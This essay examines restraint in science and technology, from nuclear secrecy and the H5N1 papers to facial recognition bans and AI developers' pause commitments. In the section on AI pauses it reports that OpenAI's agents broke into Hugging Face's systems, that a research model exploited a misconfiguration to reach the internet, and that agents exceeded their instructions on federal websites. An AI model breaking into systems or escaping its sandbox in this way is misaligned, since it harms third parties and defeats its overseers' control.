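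In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, and distinguishes several kinds. In a data hazard, the danger is in specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to guide a capable person, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. In an attention hazard, someone makes information that is already public more dangerous by pointing out how useful it is.

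Withholding information can draw attention to it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use the results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. American journals stopped publishing fission research in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of papers, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

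A country can also have selfish reasons to hold back research. Bostrom suggests that a country well ahead of its rivals may lose by inventing better weapons, because the designs leak and everyone ends up with them. The United States, for example, depends heavily on electronics, so it might be wise not to push ahead with weapons that destroy electronics.

The best reason for caution is that publication is irreversible, whereas a researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later. A society can lose the unwritten skills needed to build something, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about nuclear weapons, but print preserves whatever people can write down. Irreversibility favours waiting when the harm could be very large and nobody else is close to the same result. If another laboratory will publish the result in six months, waiting delays its release by only six months, and people working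 on defences lose the same time.

### Harm without an artifact

Some research could hurt people without anyone building anything. Kitcher's main case is research into whether women or members of racial minorities are by nature less suited to certain roles. He argues that scientists ought not to do it if five conditions hold:

1. If the public takes the evidence to show inequality, old prejudices will revive. If the public takes it to show equality, they will hardly weaken.
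2. Revived prejudice will make the lives of disadvantaged people worse, for instance by ending programmes that help them.
3. People give claims of natural inequality more credit than the evidence deserves.
4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the chance that the claim is true at about 0.5.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat 0.5 as nearly 1.

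On these assumptions no result brings disadvantaged people a noticeable gain, so the expected loss to them is at least

chance that the evidence is indecisive × harm from revived prejudice

Kitcher thinks Mill's principles support his conclusion. Mill most valued the freedom to pursue one's own good in one's own way, and research of this kind can take some of that freedom from people who already have less of it.

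But Kitcher opposes a ban. If a government forbade the research, people would assume it was hiding an unpleasant truth, and the prejudice would grow. He expects withdrawing public money to backfire in the same way. He also doubts that appeals to conscience will work, because the researchers drawn to these questions are the ones most likely to deny his premises.

In a reply that Eigi describes, Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin took that last difficulty further, arguing that if conscientious scientists leave the field, most of those who remain will already believe in natural inferiority. Kitcher answered in 2007 that nobody would take up some of the abandoned work, and that conscientious scientists could still criticise the rest. Eigi would rather keep the research open and make criticism more effective. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, she argues that a group of researchers that ignores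 serious criticism of its assumptions has not produced knowledge, so others may refuse to treat its claims as science.

Kitcher has good historical evidence of bias. From skull measurement in the nineteenth century to later work on intelligence, people repeatedly accepted claims of natural inequality until critics exposed their flaws. He admits that establishing the first two conditions would take detailed sociological work. The fifth condition is also very demanding, and today's public may not meet it. Eigi's remedy seems better where criticism reaches the public before the programmes have ended, and Kitcher's where it arrives later.

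### What 41 researchers avoided

Many scientists do hold back of their own accord, though often for less noble reasons than Kitcher's. In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 American academics about knowledge "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce". They were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine people who studied drugs and alcohol, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists and a computer scientist. She had approached 95 people, most of them chosen at random from highly ranked departments. She published the first results with Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz in *Science* in 2005. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk 2011) gives a fuller account.

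CBS News reported that half of the researchers said formal limits constrained them, and more than half said informal or unspoken rules did. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* reports that about 42% described public censure of their own work. And 39% said that they or their colleagues had dropped or not published something because it went against their discipline's accepted views.

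Most of them accepted limits on methods but not on findings, yet many avoided certain findings anyway. Of the 41, 36 wanted journals to reject papers that used unethical methods, but 37 opposed rejecting papers whose results clashed with social norms. Twenty-eight agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth whatever its ethical or social implications, and 23 agreed that society may limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten agreed with both.

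Informal limits probably outweighed formal ones because nobody knows exactly what they prohibit. Researchers can read the rules on human subjects and design a study that complies, but they avoid anything that might break an unwritten rule. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of trouble. One addiction researcher knew that rewarding cocaine users with vouchers for clean urine tests worked very well, but his group avoided studying it because they imagined how it would look in the local newspaper. An activist accused another researcher of "murderous behavior" over an anonymous survey of people with HIV. The police and the university supported him, but he still became more cautious about what he asked.

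Unwritten rules are also harder to change. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* points out that formal rules are at least visible, so people can campaign against them. Scientists may also misjudge where the unwritten limits are. A microbiologist told Kempner that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant on the genetics of race, but by 2011 other scientists were studying it.

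The 42% comes from a small sample, so the true figure could be below 30% or above 50%. The sample also left out people who had quit research because of controversy, so it may understate the problem. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner studied sex researchers after conservatives in Congress had attacked their grants. According to Kempner and colleagues, many felt silenced, and even those who became more determined after the attack cut the most controversial parts of their proposals to get funding.

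*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a 2024 survey, asked about ten contested conclusions. More conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten, though the correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.35. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* calls such social pressure "soft censorship" and notes that it can be kindly meant, as when a mentor warns a student that a topic could ruin a career.

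The addiction researcher's decision meets the minimum criteria for restraint, but it was not a "resisted temptation" in AI Impacts' sense, because he feared trouble for his own group.

### Secrecy after the discovery

Governments more often act once a discovery exists. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce the material for them is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until officials release it. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it, as is ordinarily required. The law can also cover private work. In 2001 the US government classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium developed by an Australian company, Silex. This method is close to the research that had worried Sinsheimer.

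The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions, and a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the article appeared, and no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional. The lawsuit had also created an attention hazard, because readers could infer from it that Morland was probably right.

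Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and the inventor can claim compensation. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented, but protests persuaded the government to lift the order within two months.

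A government restrains itself when it keeps its own research secret, but it suppresses other people's work when it stops someone like Davida or Morland from publishing. Either way, it does not give up the artifact, because it may still build what it has classified.

For most science, American policy favours openness. Under a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work that scientists would ordinarily publish. The policy gives researchers a clear rule, but it leaves a gap when open research produces something that looks dangerous.

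### Two papers about bird flu

The H5N1 experiments of 2011, which led researchers to pause such work in January 2012, fell into this gap. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but very rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam made a version that could spread between mammals and submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin did similar work and submitted theirs to *Nature*.

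In 2002 a team made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. After the outcry, a group of leading journals declared that an editor may sometimes judge a paper too harmful to publish. The US government later asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, to review both H5N1 papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never asked for such cuts before. The board could only advise, and the government had no simple way to enforce its advice because the research was unclassified.

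Supporters of the cuts argued that even a small chance of a man-made pandemic was too much, given how many people it could kill. Their opponents replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the work. There was also no workable system for deciding which scientists could see the full papers. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

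In March the board considered revised papers and new information, including evidence that the Rotterdam virus was less deadly than many people had assumed. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Meanwhile the Dutch government had treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export and told him he needed a licence to send it abroad. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

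Bostrom's distinctions help explain why the cuts would have achieved so little by then. The cuts could have reduced the data hazard, though several versions of the papers were already circulating. They could not have reduced the idea hazard, because it was public knowledge that the experiments had worked, and months of news coverage had made the attention hazard worse. Allowing publication in March was reasonable, but mainly because a better opportunity for restraint had passed. A funder could have weighed the risks before the experiments began, when there were no results to leak.

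Nobody is known to have misused either paper, which is reassuring but not very informative about the risk. If the chance of misuse were one in a thousand each year, there would still be a 98.6% chance of seeing none in fourteen years.

### What a reader would still need

The main disagreement is over whether people can allow the research and restrain only the artifact. Those who defend free inquiry usually say that science produces knowledge and that society can decide later how to use it. Kitcher doubts that research and its uses can be separated so clearly. On his account, a researcher does pure science only if they can justify ignoring its practical uses. A physicist who works on superstrings probably can, because nobody can foresee an application, but an engineer who builds rockets cannot justify ignoring where they land.

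Foreseeing an application isn't enough to justify stopping the research, however. One also has to ask how much difference publication would make:

added harm from publishing = number of people who try × (chance of success with the paper − chance without it) × harm from each success

The difference in brackets varies greatly between fields.

| Field | What someone with a full description still needs | Where control works best |
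|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make | The material |
| The most advanced AI | Thousands of specialised chips, or a copy of a trained model | The chips and the trained models |
| Dangerous viruses | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | Laboratories and suppliers, and sometimes the details |
| Encryption | A computer | Almost nowhere |
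| Claims about human groups | Nothing | The decision to do the research |

Keeping most nuclear weapon design information secret may slow a weapons programme slightly, but guarding the fissile material does more. Three young physicists at Livermore produced a credible design, but they could not have built a bomb without plutonium. The nuclear knowledge most worth keeping secret is how to make the material, because a simple way to enrich uranium would remove the obstacle that the other controls depend on.

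*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that limits on AI training are practical to verify because the chips are expensive and specialised and developers need thousands of them. Better algorithms make those limits less effective, so the proposed agreement also restricts some research. A trained model is much easier to spread than chips, since anyone with the file can copy it.

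Publishing an encryption method is nearly the same as distributing the product. MIT Press published the code for the encryption program PGP as a book, which a reader with a scanner could turn back into a working program. Controls on the artifact could therefore achieve little, and controls on the knowledge would have had to stop mathematicians from publishing.

Biology lies between these cases, and people disagree about where. In 2002 a team made poliovirus from the published sequence, bought materials and their own skill, without needing any natural virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but published papers were not enough for it. When it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it injured nobody because it had used a harmless strain. Machines and commercial suppliers now do more of the work that once required practical skill. As they improve, the same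 paper becomes more useful to readers who lack that skill, and the case for withholding details gets stronger.

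## Who does the restraining

A virologist who withholds the details of an experiment restrains only herself. A funder can stop everyone it pays from doing such experiments, and a government can stop everyone on its territory. These agents also differ in what commits them to a decision and how easily they can reverse it.

| Agent | Whom it can bind | What holds it to its word | How its restraint ends |
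|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everyone on its territory, and its own agencies | Courts, voters, treaty partners | Repeal, withdrawal from a treaty, a new government |
| Scientific community | People who need its journals, grants or good opinion | Reputation | Opinion in the field shifts, or an outsider goes ahead |
| Firm | Its staff, and its customers through contracts | Managers, staff, publicity | Management rewrites the policy |
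| Public | Its government, or in a small community its own members | The law that follows a vote, or the neighbours | Another vote, or the end of a fixed term |

A public here means people who decide together, whether in a referendum, through a local council or as a community. Voters usually need a state to carry out their decision, but officials can't drop it as quietly as they can a policy of their own.

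States have the widest reach, and they can extend it by treaty. But each government can undo restraints imposed by the last one.

A scientific profession can restrain only people who want something from it. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA worked because nearly everyone able to do the experiments cared what other biologists thought. A profession can't restrain a company with its own money, a military laboratory that publishes nothing, or a researcher who no longer cares about colleagues' approval. Most geneticists condemned He Jiankui for editing embryos, but his prison sentence came from a Chinese court.

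### Alone or together

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, separates individual from collective restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A single actor can practise individual restraint without anyone's cooperation, while collective restraint involves several actors slowing down because they have agreed to or an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is writing about slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, but the distinction also applies to other technologies.

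Carlsmith describes two forms of individual restraint. In "burning a lead", a developer that is ahead uses some of its lead to work on safety, so it slows down without falling behind. In "dropping out of the race", a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. It might do this because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if somebody else will take that risk anyway. It might also hope to ease the pressure on its rivals, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. A developer that drops out can still do safety research for others to use.

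A cautious actor can restrain itself without needing others to agree. Acting alone also avoids creating a central authority with power over everybody, one of Carlsmith's main worries about collective restraint. But a developer with a six-month lead can gain at most six months this way, and if it drops out, the others go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about collective restraint within a country than between countries, though he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules. A government can impose the same rule on every company, but no world government exists to do this for countries, and he isn't sure that one would be desirable. Companies can't easily organize restraint among themselves, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products may count as a cartel under competition law.

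### Votes and neighbours

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against the reactor. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power that December.

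Austria had paid for a whole nuclear plant but not yet sold any electricity from it when its people voted, very narrowly and for mixed reasons, to abandon the nuclear programme. The owners kept the reactor in working order until 1985 in case the decision was reversed. The Chernobyl accident followed a year later, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution. The decision has outlasted many that governments took with large majorities.

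In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, though field research stayed legal. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from such crops, but parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Parliament has now extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030. Because each extension requires a vote, this is still a moratorium rather than a ban, though a 25-year one. It has probably cost Swiss farmers little, because few of the available crops suited them and many of their customers didn't want modified food.

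Some communities decide together which technologies their members may adopt. Among the Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year. In the early twentieth century many districts refused telephones in the home, fearing that they would disrupt family life and replace visits. Later many allowed several families to share a telephone in an outdoor booth. Districts can loosen this kind of restriction gradually through their regular reviews. A member who defies the rules risks shunning. The rules bind only people who chose baptism as adults, so neighbours outside the church can still buy telephones.

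American cities have used ordinary local law against facial recognition, software that identifies people by their faces. San Francisco banned its use by city departments in May 2019, and Oakland became the third city to do so that July. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, argued for more such bans and moratoria, which he thought need not be permanent. His best argument is that technology companies can wait until activists run out of energy, whereas a ban forces the companies to seek permission first. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a campaign page, lists Boston, Portland and Minneapolis among the cities with bans, and reports more than 22,000 facial recognition searches by New York's police between 2016 and 2019.

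A city's ban on facial recognition binds only its own departments, and San Francisco's police have asked other agencies to run searches for them. Councils can also change their minds. In 2022, less than two years after banning the technology, New Orleans let its police use it to investigate serious crimes. Ending its use also doesn't undo its earlier effects. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police no longer use it, but cases that involved it are still in the criminal justice system.

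Local governments can also bind companies. In May 2026 Erie County, which includes Buffalo, barred businesses from using facial recognition after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans, according to Maung (2026) in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*.

### Three companies and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three large suppliers of facial recognition, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, announced limits on the technology within four days of one another. *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (EPIC, 2020) and *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) record what they promised.

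| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Exit condition | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | None | Kept, but IBM has built face matching for a government |
| Amazon | To bar police from using its software | One year | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Not to sell to US police departments | A national law "grounded in human rights" | Still in force, because Congress has passed no such law |

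IBM abandoned a product, while Amazon and Microsoft restricted who could use theirs. Both Amazon and Microsoft left open the possibility of lifting their restrictions, so they were also delaying. Computer Weekly reported that Google had taken what it called a "cautious approach" since the end of 2018, so it had less to withdraw.

IBM gave up little by withdrawing. Its facial recognition business was already minimal, and the Associated Press thought the decision unlikely to affect IBM's profits, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. IBM still seemed to be supplying police with crime-prediction software. Police forces could also still buy facial recognition after the three companies withdrew, because specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI went on selling it.

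In 2023 IBM won a British government contract, worth about £55 million, for a system that includes matching faces for the police and immigration services. IBM said that the system was neither general-purpose software nor mass surveillance. On that reading, IBM kept its 2020 promise, but many people at the time had understood the promise more broadly.

Shortly before its one-year moratorium was due to expire on 10 June 2021, Amazon made it indefinite. Crockford, who directs a technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, called this "a major milestone". Amazon's terms of service now define the moratorium narrowly, so that it covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations but not searches for missing people. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI had begun a project with Amazon's image-analysis software. Amazon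 could reply that the moratorium does not cover, for example, software that searches pictures for weapons.

Microsoft made its return conditional on action by Congress. More than six years later, lawmakers are still introducing bills. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that the latest would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. Microsoft had earlier supported legislation that let police use the technology within limits. It may have expected a fairly short wait, but its refusal has lasted because Congress hasn't acted.

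### Weapons, pauses and a restricted model

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue other work for the military. It removed the list in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The removal doesn't show that Google started building weapons, but doing so would no longer break its published commitment.

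In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

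Anthropic (2026) adds three difficulties. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND, a research institute, calls its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

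In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic withdrew its promise to drop out of the race but still promises to burn a lead. It will delay as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

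In February, therefore, Anthropic gave up a promise to delay; it did not delay, restrict or abandon any technology. It dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would probably have become expensive. It says that the safeguards it had needed until then came "at reasonable costs". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments. Anthropic defends itself by saying that it had always described the policy as a "living document". But a company that can rewrite its own rule can't offer others much assurance. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May.

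In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already built, because it was unusually good at hacking. Only selected organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in their software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. The delay resembles burning a lead, but Anthropic held back a product and not its research.

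OpenAI delayed its own training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research and describes a new monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

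The second pause came in late September 2026, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly reached the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause was a delay with a vague exit condition, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met the condition when it resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, a restriction that has outlasted the pause.

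Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The findings show why outside testers would have been more useful before the restart, though they don't mean that OpenAI restarted too early, since every large computer system has flaws.

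### Restraint or positioning?

Sceptics see voluntary limits as a way for companies to get ahead of regulation. The facial recognition promises fit this suspicion well. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) points out that IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress while Congress was considering police reform. Amazon and Microsoft called for legislation when they announced their own limits. A company that has just restrained itself looks responsible and can expect lawmakers to listen to it when they write the rules. If a law becomes less likely, the company has less reason to continue. Anthropic named the anti-regulatory climate as one reason for changing its policy.

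The usual reply is that a decision can count as restraint whatever its motive. A company that turns down police business to please Congress meets the minimum for restraint if it could have made the sales and had a reason to. Positioning can also lead to collective restraint. Anthropic said it hoped its policy would inform legislation, and GovAI finds that such company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The reply is good but limited, because Anthropic describes these laws as requiring developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker duty than having to stop.

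The two explanations predict different behaviour once restraint requires a large sacrifice, so four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart: what the company gave up, how long it held back, whether outsiders could verify that it was holding back, and what it did when rivals advanced.

| Commitment | Cost | Duration | Outside check | When rivals advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, facial recognition | Small | Since 2020 | None | Stayed out of the general market |
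| Amazon and Microsoft, police sales | Some possible sales | Since 2020 | None | Stayed out |
| Google, weapons | A military contract and possible successors | Six years and eight months | None | Removed the promise |
| Anthropic, promise to pause | No pause announced | Two years and five months | None that could stop a change | Withdrew the promise |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About two months of general sales | About two months | None required | Too short to tell |
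| OpenAI, second pause | Idle research | Six days from announcement to restart | Evaluators, after the restart | Too short to tell |

How long a promise lasts is weak evidence of sincerity by itself, because a company can keep a promise for decades if doing so takes little sacrifice. IBM's has lasted longer than Anthropic's did, but IBM has never had much temptation to break it. Google's is more informative. Google gave up real business and kept its promise for years, then dropped it when competition had become fiercer. That looks more like sincere restraint that weakened under pressure than a pretense from the start, although the employees' protest shows that Google was under pressure in 2018 too.

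OpenAI's pauses score best on cost. They are hard to dismiss as publicity, because they stopped expensive training runs and followed embarrassing incidents. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and new laws. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't join in. After the first pause, Anthropic said that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

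By September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Carlsmith's distinction allows a charitable reading, in which each company would accept a rule that bound everyone but won't risk falling behind by slowing down alone. A less charitable reading is that the companies lose nothing by calling for collective restraint while the government refuses to impose it.

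Their lobbying could help decide between these readings. OpenAI says it will press for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop, even if its own models then advance more slowly. If a bill to that effect reached Congress, a company that wanted it would support strict wording, independent inspectors and penalties that applied to itself, while a company that was only positioning itself would praise the aim and try to weaken those clauses. Internal plans would be better evidence, especially any that set a date for resuming training before anyone had tested the new safeguards.

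## The instruments of restraint

A company can limit itself by changing its own policy, but restraining others requires an instrument that affects them. *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (Packin and Jabotinsky, 2024) includes rewards, penalties and public criticism among regulators' tools, and distinguishes blacklisting from banning. Sorting instruments by what they act on is more useful for comparing cases of restraint, because what an instrument acts on largely determines who can evade it.

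| Acts on | Examples | Who is reached | How binding | How to reverse it | Does the activity stay visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Criminal bans, licences | Everyone on the territory | Very: prison, fines, loss of a licence | A new law; a licensing body can change its terms sooner | Under a licence, yes; under a ban, offenders hide |
| Money | Funding bans, taxes, procurement rules | People who want public money or owe the tax | Fully, for those people | A budget or an agency's order | Only the part that the government pays for or taxes |
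| Materials | Controls on plutonium, chips or made-to-order DNA | Anyone who needs the material | Strongly, while suppliers are few | A change to a list | Yes, through sales records |
| Property | Patent exclusions, conditions in patent licences | People who hope to profit from exclusive rights | An exclusion forbids no use | A new law; a patent expires anyway | Less, because patents publish methods |
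| Liability and insurance | Lawsuits, refusal of cover | People with assets to lose | Mostly after harm has happened | A court ruling or a new law | Insurers may inspect |
| Reputation | Codes, guidelines, norms | People who care what colleagues or customers think | Weakly, unless money or law stands behind them | A change of opinion | Usually, while members talk openly |

### What each one can do

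Criminal bans reach the most people but also face the most legal obstacles. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton on human cloning in 1997, explains in *Legal and Policy Considerations* that an American government needs only a rational reason to limit an ordinary liberty such as driving, but needs a compelling reason to limit a fundamental liberty and must keep that limit as narrow as possible. A ban that affects having children might therefore fail in court. A licence is easier to defend, and licence holders have to tell the regulator what they are doing.

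A tax lets people keep using a technology but gives them a reason to look for a substitute. The United States began taxing CFCs at $1.37 a pound in 1990, on top of the limits in the Montreal Protocol, and raised the rate as the deadline for ending production approached.

Governments can control materials at home as well as through export controls like those on chips. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before they ship. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order issued in May, directs agencies that fund biology to make sure their researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that follow federal screening rules. This uses the government's buying power to control a material, but someone with private money can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

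A patent exclusion removes one reason to develop a technology. World trade rules let a country refuse patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality. Since 1998 the European Union has refused patents on processes that clone people or alter the genes they pass on, and on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. In 2011 its highest court applied this rule to inventions that depend on destroying an embryo, even if somebody else destroyed it long before. American law bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, but this has little effect because the government is the only customer. The exclusion can backfire with a commercial invention, because a company that can't get a patent may keep its method secret, and rivals who work it out can use it freely.

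A patent held by a cautious owner may restrain the use of a technology more than having no patent would. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR. In 2016 it licensed them to Monsanto on condition that the company not use the technology to make sterile seeds or gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. Such conditions bind only the licensee and end when the patent expires.

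Courts have been reluctant to use patents to enforce other rules. The University of California patented the rat insulin gene, which its researchers had first cloned with a carrier that NIH had not certified. In 1995 a federal judge ruled against the university and, Cook-Deegan reports, questioned its account of the episode. In 1997 an appeals court held that breaking NIH's rules had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent, though it struck down the main claims for another reason.

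Liability restrains people who can pay for the harm they cause and who expect someone to trace it to them. NBAC adds that malpractice law works best where doctors already agree on when and how to use a procedure, and they may not yet agree about a new one. Insurers can stop a project before it does any harm by refusing to cover it. In the 1950s American companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations while private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover. Congress removed this restraint in 1957 by capping the industry's liability and promising up to $500 million of public money.

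Concern for their reputation can lead people to follow even a rule they think is silly. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist on the committee that developed NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, called the dangers imaginary but followed the guidelines anyway. He also had a financial reason to comply. When an environmental group found that a document was missing from his file, his grants for this work were on hold for five months until investigators cleared him.

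### Statutes and softer rules

People who want restraint written into law argue that no softer instrument covers everyone. In 1997 an American who wanted to clone a person would have faced a ban on federal funding, a request for a voluntary moratorium, ethics boards at institutions with federal grants, and malpractice law. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that existing law would discourage premature attempts but would not prohibit them all. Softer rules may also miss the people it is most important to stop.

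Others prefer softer instruments because legislators have to write rules for situations they can't yet picture. British law, for example, required a man's written consent before a clinic could use his sperm. In the 1990s doctors took sperm from a man in a coma, who could not consent, and his wife wanted to have his child. Cook-Deegan describes the "artful solution" of sending the sperm to another European country for the treatment.

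The best evidence for soft rules is NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Because they were not law, NIH could relax them within a few years, and they have lasted nearly half a century. In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

But the guidelines may have survived partly by luck. The San Francisco researchers who cloned the insulin gene knew by early March 1977 that they had broken the rules, while Congress was considering bills to replace them. The public didn't learn of the breach until the end of September. Cook-Deegan thinks that disclosure in the spring might have led to stricter legislation. He believes this would have been a serious mistake, since the feared hazards did not appear, but the episode also shows that a profession that polices itself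 can hide its failures.

Withdrawing public money lies between a criminal ban and a voluntary code. It binds everyone who takes the money and leaves everyone else free.

### Fetal and embryo research

In the early 1970s Americans read about Scandinavian research on tissue from aborted fetuses, and then learned that NIH was paying for some fetal research too. Protesters marched in Washington. In 1974 Congress barred research on living fetuses before or after an abortion, except to help the fetus survive. The moratorium was to last until a new national commission reported. The commission recommended allowing research that would benefit the fetus or posed only minimal risk, and applying the same standard whether or not the woman planned an abortion. The government wrote these conditions into its rules for federally funded research and ended the moratorium.

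The commission expected that fixed rules would sometimes stop worthwhile research, so it proposed an Ethics Advisory Board that could approve exceptions. The board could allow riskier studies and research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. It approved some studies of fetoscopy, a way of looking at a fetus in the womb. It also found some IVF research acceptable, but the health secretary never adopted its recommendations. In 1980 the board's budget went to a new presidential commission on bioethics. This left no board to approve such research, which created a de facto moratorium. Otis Bowen, a later health secretary, intended to create a new board but left office just before signing its charter.

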